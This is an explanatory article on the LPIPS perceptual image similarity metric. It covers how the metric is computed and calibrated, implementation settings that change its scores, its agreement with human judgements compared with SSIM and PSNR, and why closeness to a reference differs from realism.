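# LPIPS and human judgements of realism in generated images

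## How LPIPS compares two images

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) is a score for how different two images look. A program feeds both images to a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs, compares the network's internal responses, and combines the differences into one number. Identical images score zero, and lower scores mean greater similarity. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced the score along with a large set of human judgements for calibrating it.

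LPIPS is a full-reference metric, which means it compares a test image with a reference image, usually the original photograph. No-reference metrics use the test image alone. A typical use is super-resolution, which turns a small image into a larger, more detailed one. Researchers shrink a photograph, have a model enlarge it again, and measure the LPIPS distance between the result and the original. *GigaBench* (2026), a benchmark for very large images, calls LPIPS the de facto standard perceptual metric in that field. Researchers also use perceptual distances like LPIPS to train and evaluate compression, restoration and generative models. Because asking people is slow and costs money, researchers often use a low score to claim that the images look good, or even that they look real. Whether a low score supports that claim depends first on what LPIPS measures.

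### What pixel metrics miss

The older way to compare two images is pixel by pixel. Mean squared error (MSE) takes the difference between each pixel and its counterpart, squares it and averages the results. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, where higher means closer:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

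Here $L$ is the largest value a pixel can take, 255 in an ordinary image file.

MSE and PSNR treat each pixel as independent of its neighbours, so two changes that look very different can get the same score. For example, suppose the pixels in a patch of fine stripes alternate between 120 and 136. Blurring the patch until the stripes vanish sets every pixel to 128. Each pixel has changed by 8, so the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is about 30 dB. Brightening the original patch by 8 gives the same MSE and PSNR but leaves the stripes intact. Zhang and colleagues give blur as a well-known example of a large change in appearance with a small change in pixels.

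Images with equal PSNR can get very different human ratings. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026), a paper that proposes a rival metric, gives the example of a brightened image and a lens-blurred one made from the same photograph. The two had equal PSNR, but raters scored them 4.4 and 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Saini and colleagues also gathered 24,623 pairs of distorted images whose PSNR differed by less than 0.25 dB but whose human scores differed. Choosing the better image by PSNR matched the raters 48.7% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. This is unsurprising because they selected pairs with nearly equal PSNR, but it shows that in many cases people prefer one image and PSNR doesn't help predict which.

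The structural similarity index (SSIM) was an early repair. It slides a small window over both images and compares simple statistics inside it, as Ding, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, set out:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

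The first factor compares the mean brightness $\mu$ of the two windows. The other compares their variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which is high when light and dark fall in the same places. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. SSIM works well on the stripes, where its usual constants give the brightened patch a score of about 0.998 and the blurred one about 0.48.

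SSIM has weaknesses too. Zhang and colleagues point out that it was not designed for geometric distortions, such as small shifts and warps. They also found that image pairs SSIM scored as close but a deep network scored as far apart generally contained some blur, so the stripes above make SSIM look slightly better than it is. In super-resolution, both PSNR and SSIM correlate poorly with perceived quality, according to *GigaBench*.

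### From two images to one number

LPIPS compares deep features, the responses of a trained network's inner layers, instead of pixels. The network can be AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet, which are image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The standard form of LPIPS does not train the classifier any further.

A layer in a network like this slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. Stacking the channels gives each position on the grid a list of numbers, called its response vector, that describes that part of the image. Early layers respond to small patterns such as edges, and later layers respond to larger arrangements.

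LPIPS takes five layers from VGG, with 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels. The AlexNet version also uses five layers, with 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 channels. The grids are coarse. For a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, AlexNet's first layer gives a 15 × 15 grid, the second a 7 × 7 grid and the last three only 3 × 3 each. The five layers together give 31,872 numbers per image. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026), a paper on how much of an image an attacker could reconstruct, reports the same total for this set-up.

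The arithmetic is the same in every layer. It starts by dividing each response vector by its own length, so that all vectors have length one. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). This discards how strongly a position responds and keeps the proportions between channels: (6, 8) also becomes (0.6, 0.8), so if every channel at a position responds twice as strongly, LPIPS registers no change there. Next comes the subtraction, position by position and channel by channel, of one image's vectors from the other's. The program squares each difference, multiplies it by a weight that belongs to the channel, and adds up the channels. It then averages over all positions in the layer and sums the layers. Written out:

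$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\sum_{c} w_{lc}\,\bigl(\hat y_{lpc}-\hat y^{\,0}_{lpc}\bigr)^2$$

In this formula, $x$ is the reference image and $x_0$ is the test image. The index $l$ runs over layers, $p$ over the $N_l$ positions in a layer, and $c$ over its channels. Hats mark responses scaled to unit length, and $w_{lc}$ is the weight of channel $c$ in layer $l$.

Suppose the network had a single layer with two channels and two positions, and both weights were 1. At the first position, one image gives the responses (3, 4) and the other gives (4, 3). Scaling turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). They differ by 0.2 in each channel, so the squared differences are 0.04 each and sum to 0.08. At the second position, the two images give identical responses, so the sum is 0. Averaging the two positions gives a distance of 0.04. If the second channel had a weight of zero, the first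 position would contribute only 0.04 and the distance would be 0.02.

The equation in Zhang and colleagues' paper puts the weight inside the square, so the weight is squared along with the difference. Their code squares the difference first and then applies the weight once, as in the formula above. The same order appears in torch-fidelity's *Source code for torch_fidelity.sample_similarity_lpips*, which adapts the original program. Ding and colleagues also write LPIPS with the weights outside the square, and *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* multiplies the features by the square root of the weights so that the squared distance equals LPIPS.

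With both weights at 0.5, the first position in the toy case contributes 0.04 in the code and 0.02 in the printed equation. Because the weights are never negative, any set of weights in one form has an equivalent in the other, so both forms define the same kind of distance. However, anyone who uses the published weights in the paper's equation will generally get different distances from those the code gives.

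Because LPIPS averages over positions, a difference in one part of an image raises the score less when the identical area around it is larger. *PredRA* (2026), a paper on translating one kind of medical scan into another, reports an example from a competing model that produced images of 256 × 256 pixels. Black padding, identical in the prediction and the target, filled 43.75% of each image. Cropping to the 192 × 192 pixels that held the scan raised LPIPS by 0.055, although the predicted scan had not changed. Cropping also lowered SSIM by 0.17, so the padding had improved both scores.

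The same averaging lets LPIPS score an image in tiles, as *GigaBench* did with billion-pixel images that were too large to run through a network at once. Each network response depends on a region only a few hundred pixels wide, so tiling changes the result only near the cuts.

LPIPS compares each spot in an image with the same spot in the reference, which causes problems with textures such as grass, as a later section explains.

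### Where the weights come from

Even with all weights set to 1, the formula gives a usable distance, which is twice the cosine distance between the two response vectors at each position. The "learned" in the name refers to the weights.

To learn them, Zhang and colleagues cut patches of 64 × 64 pixels from photographs and made two distorted versions of each. Some distortions were traditional, such as noise, blur, colour shifts, warps and JPEG compression. Others came from 96 small neural networks, trained briefly to produce the sort of artefacts that image-generating networks leave. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw each original patch with its two versions and chose the version closer to it, taking about three seconds each time. The training part of the resulting dataset, BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity), has about 151,400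 of these triplets, with two human choices for each.

In training, the program computes two distances for every triplet, $d_0$ from the original to one version and $d_1$ to the other. A very small auxiliary network turns the pair into a number $\hat h$ between 0 and 1, a prediction of the raters' choice $h$. The training procedure then adjusts the channel weights to reduce the loss

$$-h\log \hat h-(1-h)\log(1-\hat h)$$

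which is small when the prediction is near the actual choice. If the two raters disagreed, $h$ is 0.5. After every step the procedure sets any negative weight to zero, because a larger difference in some channel should never make two images count as more alike. The auxiliary network has no role once training is over, and LPIPS keeps only the weights.

LPIPS learns few weights from human judgements. With VGG, it learns one for each of the network's 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 + 512 = 1,472 channels, and with AlexNet it learns 1,152. VGG's convolutional layers take up 58.9 MB, or roughly 14.7 million numbers at four bytes each, so there is about one weight fitted to human judgements for every ten thousand learned by classifying photographs. Many of the fitted weights are exactly zero. In AlexNet, this is true of 79.7% of the weights in the first layer, 27.7% in the last, and about half overall. In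 effect, the calibration uses people's choices to decide which of a classifier's existing channels count, and by how much.

Zhang and colleagues call this version *lin* because it adds only a linear weighting to a frozen network. They also built *tune*, which starts from the same classifier but can change all of its weights during training, and *scratch*, which starts from random weights and learns everything from the BAPPS choices. Their software includes trained *lin* weights for all three networks but only training scripts for *tune* and *scratch*, so LPIPS scores in papers normally come from *lin*.

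### Settings that change the number

Two papers that both report "LPIPS" can have calculated it in rather different ways. The original package, documented on PyPI's *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset* page, takes colour images with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, and the example uses 64 × 64 images. AlexNet is the default because it is the fastest network and the best for scoring. The page suggests VGG for training a model to minimise the distance, because it is closer to the "perceptual losses" that people already used for training. Another option turns off the learned weights and counts all channels equally.

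It is easy to give LPIPS pixel values in the wrong range, and the output doesn't show the error. *FreeTimeGS++* (2026) describes a case in Gaussian splatting, a technique that builds a 3D scene from photographs and renders it from new angles. The field's most common evaluation code passes images with values from 0 to 1 to a program that assumes −1 to 1. This halves the images' contrast and systematically lowers LPIPS, making every method look better than it should. Two papers' PSNR and SSIM scores can agree even when their LPIPS scores are not comparable. *FreeTimeGS++* keeps the flawed convention so that its scores can be compared with earlier work, which is reasonable within the field but means they can't be compared with scores from other fields.

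Reimplementations of LPIPS differ in the input range they expect by default. IQA-PyTorch's *pyiqa.archs.lpips_arch* takes images from 0 to 1 and converts them, while the version in Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)* assumes −1 to 1. Both call the option that controls this "normalize", but with opposite defaults. The weights also differ by version. According to IQA-PyTorch's documentation, version 0.0 contained a normalisation bug and 0.1 is the default. The PyPI page includes a request that authors state which version they used.

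The choice of network matters most, because scores from different networks are not on the same scale. AlexNet and VGG have different filters, different numbers of channels and separately trained weights, and training does not match the size of their distances. The auxiliary network only had to predict which of two patches a rater would pick, which it could do equally well from large or small distances. If one image scores 0.15 with AlexNet and another scores 0.20 with VGG, the scores do not show which is closer to its reference.

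Published tables mix LPIPS scores computed with different networks. *NerfBaselines* (Kulhanek and Sattler, 2024) found that some papers on 3D scene rendering use AlexNet and others use VGG, and that they also differ in image size and SSIM parameters. The choice of network can affect whether a change appears to make images worse. In *SimpleTet* (2026), also on 3D rendering, adding supersampling (computing extra samples per pixel to smooth edges) made LPIPS slightly worse with AlexNet but left it about the same with VGG.

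Even with the network fixed, an LPIPS score means little unless it is compared with another score on the same images with the same settings. In Kulhanek and Sattler's results, the rendering method Zip-NeRF scored from 0.081 to 0.317 with AlexNet, depending on the scene.

Image size also affects LPIPS. The filters cover a fixed number of pixels, so each one covers a smaller part of the scene when the image is enlarged. Saini and colleagues rescored a standard set of distorted images at 512 pixels on the short side instead of 256. The rank correlation between LPIPS with VGG and the human scores fell from 0.757 to 0.661, although the pictures and raters were the same.

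Careful papers therefore report these settings so that other groups can compute comparable scores. *AudioLift* (2026), which animates portraits from speech, gives the canvas size (512 × 512), the conversion of pixel values (divide by 127.5 and subtract 1), the network (AlexNet) and the LPIPS version (0.1).

### Closer, better or real

The weights in LPIPS come from people's judgements of which of two images is closer to a third. Studies of generated images often have people judge something else, and the two kinds of judgement may not agree.

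Suppose a model enlarges a tiny photograph of a shop front in two ways. One result is blurry, but each smudge sits where a letter of the sign was. The other is crisp, with well-formed letters that spell the wrong name. Raters who see the original and are asked which result is closer to it are judging fidelity, meaning how closely an image reproduces the content of its reference. They may well split, some going by the layout of the letters and others by the sharpness.

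Asking raters which result looks better measures perceived quality, and the crisp one probably wins. Asking them whether each result is a real photograph measures realism, which is how much an image looks like a real photograph, regardless of what it is compared with. The wrong name on the sign doesn't count against the crisp image, because the raters don't know what the sign said.

Most of the studies in later sections measure perceived quality, which is related to realism but not the same. An obviously computer-made picture can be pleasant to look at, for example. Zhang and colleagues state that BAPPS concerns similarity, not quality.

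They also worried that "closer" is ambiguous. A rater could call a red circle closer to a red square, going by colour, or to a blue circle, going by shape. As a check, they ran a second test in which people saw two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether the patches were the same or different. That question has a correct answer, so it depends less on how the rater chooses to judge.

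Studies differ in the question they ask raters and in how they collect and summarise the answers. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, the rater must pick one of two images, so random guessing selects each image about 50% of the time.

BAPPS uses this format, and its scoring makes the percentages look low. For each pair, a metric's score is the share of raters who made the same choice. If four of five people pick the left patch, a metric that puts the left patch closer to the reference gets 80%, and one that puts the right patch closer gets 20%. People do not reach 100% either. When a fraction $p$ of raters prefer one patch, two randomly chosen people agree on average $p^2+(1-p)^2$ of the time, which is 68% for a four-to-one split. A metric that always matched the majority would score 80% on such pairs, so a metric can in principle score higher than a typical person.

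A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of the marks that raters give one image, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. The older collections of distorted photographs use MOS. TID2013, the largest of those that Zhang and colleagues list, has about 500,000 judgements of 3,000 distorted images made from only 25 originals. Scales vary between collections, and TID2013's runs from 0 to 9, so a MOS of 4 can be excellent in one and mediocre in another. An average also doesn't show how much raters disagree, because five marks of 3 give the same MOS as two 1s, a 3 and two 5s.

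To check a metric against opinion scores, researchers mostly use Spearman's rank correlation (SRCC), which measures how well two orderings agree. It runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders through 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order. With $n$ images, no ties, and $\delta_i$ the difference between the two ranks of image $i$,

$$\mathrm{SRCC}=1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If a metric ranks four images as people do but swaps the top two, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the SRCC is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A low LPIPS should go with a high opinion score, so the raw SRCC for LPIPS is negative, and papers generally report it with the sign flipped.

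SRCC depends only on rank order, so it can compare metrics that use different scales, such as 0 to 1 and decibels. But a large collection contains many easy comparisons, such as a barely altered photograph against a ruined one, and a metric can get a high SRCC from those while doing badly on images of similar quality. Saini and colleagues therefore also counted how often, in each pair, a metric put the image that people preferred closer to the reference.

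## The case that LPIPS tracks human judgement

The main reason to trust LPIPS is that it predicts better than PSNR or SSIM which of two altered copies of an image patch people will pick as closer to the original. Most of the evidence comes from BAPPS, the set of human judgements that Zhang and colleagues published with LPIPS.

### Collecting the judgements

BAPPS holds about 484,000 forced choices between two versions of a patch, plus 28,800 answers from a test in which people said whether two briefly shown patches were the same or different. Zhang and colleagues chose to cover many distortions rather than collect many votes per patch. TID2013 has 24 kinds of distortion at five fixed strengths, while BAPPS has 425 kinds at continuously varying strengths, mostly because they chained simple distortions together, such as a blur followed by a colour shift. Each patch got only two votes in the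 training part and five in the test part.

The study that introduced LPIPS used patches of 64 × 64 pixels, partly because whole images vary too much for any study to cover a reasonable share of them. Small patches also lead raters to judge low-level appearance, such as sharpness and colour, because they reveal little of what the picture shows.

The test part has six sets and uses different photographs from the training part. Two sets contain the kinds of synthetic distortion used in training (traditional ones and the artefacts of small neural networks). The other four contain outputs of real algorithms for super-resolution, frame interpolation (creating a video frame between two existing ones), video deblurring and colourisation. The training part has no such outputs, and Zhang and colleagues regard them as the true test of a metric.

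The test included 15 pairs with an obvious answer, such as heavy noise against light noise, to catch careless workers. About 90% of workers got at least 14 right.

### The 2018 results

The table gives the 2AFC scores from the original paper, as percentages. Pixel distance ranks two versions of a patch exactly as PSNR does.

| Method | Synthetic distortions | Real algorithms | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
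| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Pixel distance | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| Network with random weights | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| Best self-supervised network | 76.4 | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| VGG, uncalibrated | 75.7 | 62.6 | 67.0 |
| AlexNet, uncalibrated | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| VGG, standard LPIPS | 79.4 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| AlexNet, standard LPIPS | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| VGG, fully retrained | 81.4 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
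| People with one another | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

The uncalibrated networks did surprisingly well in 2018. Distances between their deep features matched raters 67 to 69% of the time, compared with about 63% for SSIM and pixel distance, even though the networks had been trained only to name objects in photographs and not on human judgements of similarity.

Training a network to name objects wasn't essential either. Self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images by solving a made-up task such as putting shuffled tiles back in order, scored between 67.2 and 68.4%. Even filters set by a simple clustering method reached 66.6%. A network with random weights got only 64.3%, so the training matters, not just the network's structure.

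Zhang and colleagues concluded that perceptual similarity emerges in networks that have learned to represent images well.

The same-or-different test supports this. In that test, a good metric gives its smallest distances to the pairs that people mistook for identical. Across a range of networks built like AlexNet, scores on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.928, so a network that did well on one also tended to do well on the other. This is evidence that the forced choices reflect what people can see, and not only how they interpreted "closer". However, Zhang and colleagues ran the same-or-different test only on synthetic distortions, not on outputs of real algorithms.

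Calibrating the channel weights raised the average score on real algorithms slightly, by 0.3 points for AlexNet, 1.1 for SqueezeNet and 1.5 for VGG. Retraining the whole network on the judgements brought VGG within about a point of the human figure on synthetic distortions, but on real algorithms all three fully retrained networks scored between 0.1 and 1 point lower than their reweighted versions. These gaps are small, but they show that training on 300,000 judgements of artificial damage helped little with other kinds of image. New judgements can still help with the kind of image they cover. In *CLPIPS* (2026), retuning LPIPS raised its rank correlation with human rankings of AI-generated images from 0.432 to 0.524.

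### How good is 69%?

Standard LPIPS with VGG scores 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing and 73.9% for humans. It covers 19.2 of the 23.9 points between guessing and the human score, or about 80%. SSIM covers about 55%.

A metric can score higher than the human figure. In the four-to-one example in the previous section, a typical rater scores 68%, while a metric that always sides with the majority scores 80%. In *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026) put the highest possible score on the BAPPS test sets at 79.7%. LPIPS scores a little under two thirds of the way from chance to that maximum.

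There is also a reason to think that the human figure is too high, and this one favours LPIPS. The formula behind the figure, $p^2+(1-p)^2$, in effect draws two votes at random from the five, and one time in five it draws the same vote twice, which of course agrees with itself. If $a$ is the agreement between two different raters, then

$$0.739 = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times a$$

which gives $a \approx 0.674$. On this reckoning, the LPIPS distances matched a randomly chosen rater slightly more often than a second rater would have. This is probably the most that anyone can say for LPIPS on the strength of BAPPS.

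The maximum of 79.7% is inflated too, because five voters always produce a majority, even when people in general are evenly split on a pair. With so few votes, it is hard to know how much room for improvement is left.

The PieAPP dataset gives a more reliable estimate of human agreement because about 40 people judged each pair. They too picked the version closer to a reference, but the images were larger, at 256 × 256 pixels. Zhao and colleagues report that two raters agreed 68.7% of the time, and with 40 votes the correction for repeated draws lowers this by less than a percentage point. LPIPS matched raters 64.0% of the time and SSIM 58.4%, so on these larger images LPIPS still clearly outperformed SSIM but agreed with raters less often than a second person did.

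### Where the lead over SSIM comes from

LPIPS's lead over SSIM on BAPPS depends on the type of distortion. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, compared metrics on the same test sets and reported 79.4% for LPIPS and 70.5% for SSIM on synthetic distortions. Nearly all of that gap comes from the traditional distortions, where LPIPS scored 76.0% and SSIM 60.5%. On the artefacts of small neural networks, LPIPS scored 82.8% and SSIM 80.6%.

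A likely reason is that the traditional distortions include shifts and warps, which SSIM is known to handle poorly. LPIPS also has an advantage because its weights come from judgements of the same kinds of damage. This advantage doesn't fully explain the result, since uncalibrated VGG already scored 75.7% on synthetic distortions.

On real algorithms, Ding and colleagues list 64.1% for LPIPS and 61.7% for SSIM, but the two figures are averaged differently. The LPIPS figure is the plain mean of its scores on the four sets, while the SSIM figure matches a mean that gives larger sets more weight. With plain means for both, LPIPS leads by about 3.3 points (64.1% to 60.8%) instead of 2.4. Its lead is nearly six points on super-resolution and frame interpolation, 1.6 on deblurring and 0.1 on colourisation.

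That lead is still small, partly because people disagree so much about these images. With the correction for repeated draws, two different raters agree on about 62% of the pairs from real algorithms, against about 78% of the synthetic ones. On deblurred video they agree on about 59%, which is also SSIM's score there. When raters are this divided, a good metric and a mediocre one get similar scores. The narrow lead is therefore weak evidence against LPIPS, but for the same reason BAPPS provides rather little evidence about the outputs people most want to evaluate.

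Newer reruns of BAPPS confirm that LPIPS leads but disagree about how much:

| Rerun | LPIPS | SSIM | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seidler and colleagues, AlexNet | 68.7 | 60.3 | 8.4 |
| Seidler and colleagues, VGG | 66.7 | 60.3 | 6.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66.2 | 64.1 | 2.1 |

Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, also found almost no benefit from calibration. The learned weights raised the overall score by 0.1 points for AlexNet and lowered it by 0.1 points for VGG.

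Much of the spread comes from differences in SSIM's score. On colourised patches, SSIM scores 52.2% in the rerun by Seidler and colleagues, 58.1% in the 2018 paper and 62.4% in the comparison by Ding and colleagues. The likely cause is that some versions of SSIM convert images to greyscale first, which removes the colour differences between two colourisations. The size of a lead over SSIM therefore depends partly on which version is used.

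### A database where LPIPS trails

On TID2013, Ding and colleagues found that LPIPS had a rank correlation (SRCC) of 0.670 with human scores, lower than SSIM (0.727) and even PSNR (0.687). VSI, a hand-designed metric, reached 0.897. The dataset contains whole photographs with ordinary damage such as noise, blur and compression, so this is a poor result for a metric promoted as closer to human perception.

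A difference in the question can't explain it, because raters for TID2013 and BAPPS answered practically the same question. Zhao and colleagues report that TID2013's 971 raters saw a reference with two distorted versions and picked the one that differed less from the reference. An image's score reflects how often people picked it.

The choice of network explains more. Ding and colleagues used the VGG version, which they took to be the default, although the original package defaults to AlexNet. Saini and colleagues later got the same 0.670 with VGG but 0.744 with AlexNet, just above SSIM. Zhang and colleagues had tested uncalibrated AlexNet on TID2013 in 2018, averaging over five image sizes, and it came close to FSIMc, the best older metric they tested there.

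Ding and colleagues caution that researchers have reused TID2013 and two similar databases, LIVE and CSIQ, for many years while designing metrics. The older metrics may therefore fit those images unusually well, which would put LPIPS at a disadvantage in these comparisons. SSIM scores slightly higher than LPIPS on LIVE (0.948 against 0.932) and slightly lower on CSIQ (0.865 against 0.876).

These results suggest that LPIPS is about as good as SSIM for ordinary damage to whole photographs, and clearly worse than the best hand-designed metrics. Its advantage is on small patches and on distortions that move parts of the image.

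### Getting similar scores without a deep network

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) introduces the Linear Autoregressive Similarity Index (LASI), which matches human judgements nearly as well as metrics built on trained networks. LASI uses no trained network, no human judgements and no images other than the two it compares. Its performance counts against the idea that perceptual similarity emerges from networks that have learned to see.

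LASI goes through an image in reading order. At each pixel value $x_i$, it looks for a recipe that predicts pixels from their neighbours, using only the part of the image it has already passed. The recipe is a list of weights, 12 in the main experiments, one for each of the closest earlier values:

$$\mathbf{r}_i=\arg\min_{\mathbf{r}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}0.8^{\,s_{ij}}\,\bigl(x_j-\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{n}_j\bigr)^2$$

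Here $\mathbf{r}$ is a candidate recipe, $\mathbf{n}_j$ holds the neighbours of value $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is the number of steps along rows and columns between positions $i$ and $j$. The factor $0.8^{\,s_{ij}}$ shrinks with every step, so nearby pixels count for more. For example, a good recipe copies the pixel above in an area of vertical stripes, while averaging the neighbours works well in a smooth sky. So the recipe describes the local pattern, and the LASI distance between two images is the distance between their recipes at each position, averaged over all positions.

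LASI averages 68.4% across the six BAPPS scores, against 69.2% for standard LPIPS with VGG and about 63% for MS-SSIM, a multi-scale version of SSIM. On the same-or-different test, LASI did better than LPIPS on traditional distortions and worse on neural network artefacts.

Severo and colleagues suggest that LPIPS and LASI may succeed for different reasons, or that BAPPS may not be a valid test of image quality beyond small patches. They also ran a contest between the two metrics, in which a program altered an image while keeping its distance from the reference fixed under one metric. Each metric rated some pairs of images as equally far from the reference when one looked plainly closer, and the other metric exposed these errors.

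Work by Zhao and colleagues points towards the second reading. They fitted a model to the BAPPS choices that places each patch on two axes, which seem to correspond to texture and colour. It matched raters 67.0% of the time, compared with 66.2% for LPIPS in the same study. People's choices between small distorted patches apparently depend on a few simple properties, and a metric can predict those choices well without measuring whether a face has the right shape or a sign has readable letters.

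Evidence is also mixed on whether better networks give better similarity scores. Severo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kumar and others in which more accurate image classifiers could give distances that matched people less well. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of one network, varying how much the training rewarded naming objects versus modelling what images look like. The version that best matched BAPPS raters put 60% of the weight on modelling images. So what a network learns does affect the score, but making it a better classifier doesn't reliably improve the score.

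These points weaken the inference that a metric that scores well on BAPPS will match human judgements of images in general, though they don't undermine LPIPS's results on BAPPS itself.

### Three grades of realism

In *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI*, Radoynova, Pantze and colleagues (2026) wanted computer-generated training images for software that counts virus damage in dishes of cells. They recreated one photograph of a laboratory plate in 3D software as closely as they could, then made two less realistic versions by switching off effects such as fine surface detail and camera imperfections.

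| Grade of realism | LPIPS | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.339 | 0.781 | 19.90 dB |
| Medium | 0.343 | 0.797 | 19.95 dB |
| Low | 0.431 | 0.773 | 15.30 dB |

LPIPS ranked the three renders in the right order, while SSIM and PSNR both ranked the medium version first. But the test used only one photograph, and the researchers graded the renders themselves, without a panel of raters. A random ordering of three images would be correct one time in six. The high and medium versions differ by only 0.004 in LPIPS, so in practice the score only separated the worst render from the other two.

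The set-up also made realism and fidelity rise together, because all three renders copied the same plate and the most realistic one was the most careful copy. A render of a different plate could look just as real and still get a much worse LPIPS score. Radoynova and colleagues didn't test that case, and they later judged the realism of their datasets with a different measure, which compares whole sets of images.

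### What the raters were asked

Every judgement in BAPPS compared a patch with its original. Raters either picked the closer of two versions or said whether two patches were the same, and they never had to decide whether a patch looked real. If the original was blurry or grainy, the better answer was the version that kept the blur or grain, even if the other looked cleaner or more like a good photograph.

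## The case that LPIPS measures closeness to a reference and not realism

LPIPS only adds up weighted differences between a network's responses to two images, so looking natural does not in itself lower the test image's score.

So a good image scores badly if it improves on the reference, for example by removing its grain. An equally real alternative also scores badly, such as a photograph of the same street taken a minute later, when different people are walking past.

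The formula is also symmetric, because squaring removes the sign of each difference. Scoring a blurred copy against a sharp photograph gives the same number as scoring the photograph against the copy, so you can't tell from the number which image is better. Researchers supply that information when they choose a good photograph as the reference.

Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, calls an image realistic if it is a plausible sample from some distribution, such as natural photographs. A scan of a handwritten digit is realistic among scans of digits but not among photographs. Realism therefore doesn't depend on any particular second image. Theis's objective for image compression has separate terms for distance to the target and lack of realism.

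Theis adds that no widely accepted formal measure of realism exists, and that the obvious candidate, probability, fails. Suppose a program simulates 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads very slightly more often than tails. The single most probable result is 1,000 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a bug. Theis proposes a different quantity:

$$U(x) = -\log P(x) - K(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of $x$, and $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. With logarithms to base 2, the first term is close to 1,000 bits for any sequence of tosses. A typical jumble of heads and tails also needs a program of about 1,000 bits, so $U$ is near zero. A very short program can print 1,000 heads, so $U$ is large, which marks that sequence as unrealistic. However, no program can calculate $K$ in general. Distance to a reference is much easier to calculate, which probably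 helps explain why researchers use it in place of realism.

### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that closeness to the original and realism can conflict. In their setup, noise, blur or shrinking turns an original image $X$ into a damaged version $Y$, and a restoration algorithm receives only $Y$ and outputs an estimate $\hat X$. Their "distortion" is the average distance $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]$ between originals and estimates, where $\Delta$ can be any score that is never negative and is zero for identical images.

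Their "perceptual quality" is realism, and they measure it on all of an algorithm's outputs together, as the gap $d(p_X,p_{\hat X})$ between the distribution of natural images and the distribution of outputs. This has a direct link to tests with people. Suppose an observer sees one image, equally likely to be a real photograph or an output, and has to say which. The best possible observer is right with probability

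$$p_{\text{success}}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_{TV}(p_X,p_{\hat X})$$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the outputs follow the distribution of natural images exactly, even the best observer can only guess.

Blau and Michaeli then ask how realistic the outputs can be if the average distance must not exceed $D$. If $A_D$ is the set of all algorithms that keep to this limit, the smallest gap that any of them achieves is

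$$P(D)=\min_{\hat X\in A_D} d(p_X,p_{\hat X})$$

Their main theorem is that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, and that it is convex if the gap $d$ is convex in its second argument, as most common measures of the gap between distributions are. Convexity makes the curve steepest at low distortion, so an algorithm that is already very accurate has to give up the most realism for the same small gain in accuracy.

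The theorem needs no assumption about $\Delta$, so it holds for LPIPS as well as squared error. A larger $D$ only adds algorithms to choose from, so the best available realism can't get worse. Convexity follows because choosing between two algorithms by coin toss gives an average distance halfway between theirs, whichever distance measure is used.

However, a curve that never rises can still be flat. If the algorithm with the lowest distortion already had perfectly realistic outputs, $P(D)$ would be zero everywhere and there would be no conflict. Two further theorems address this possibility when the damage loses information, so that several originals could have produced the same $Y$. If a single algorithm minimises the distance, its outputs may match the distribution of natural images in one setting, but an arbitrarily small change in the setting can break the match. If several algorithms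 tie for the minimum, at least one of them has outputs that don't match. Blau and Michaeli note that ties can happen with deep features, because different images can produce the same responses. So minimising LPIPS doesn't guarantee realism, though a particular algorithm with a low score may still produce realistic images.

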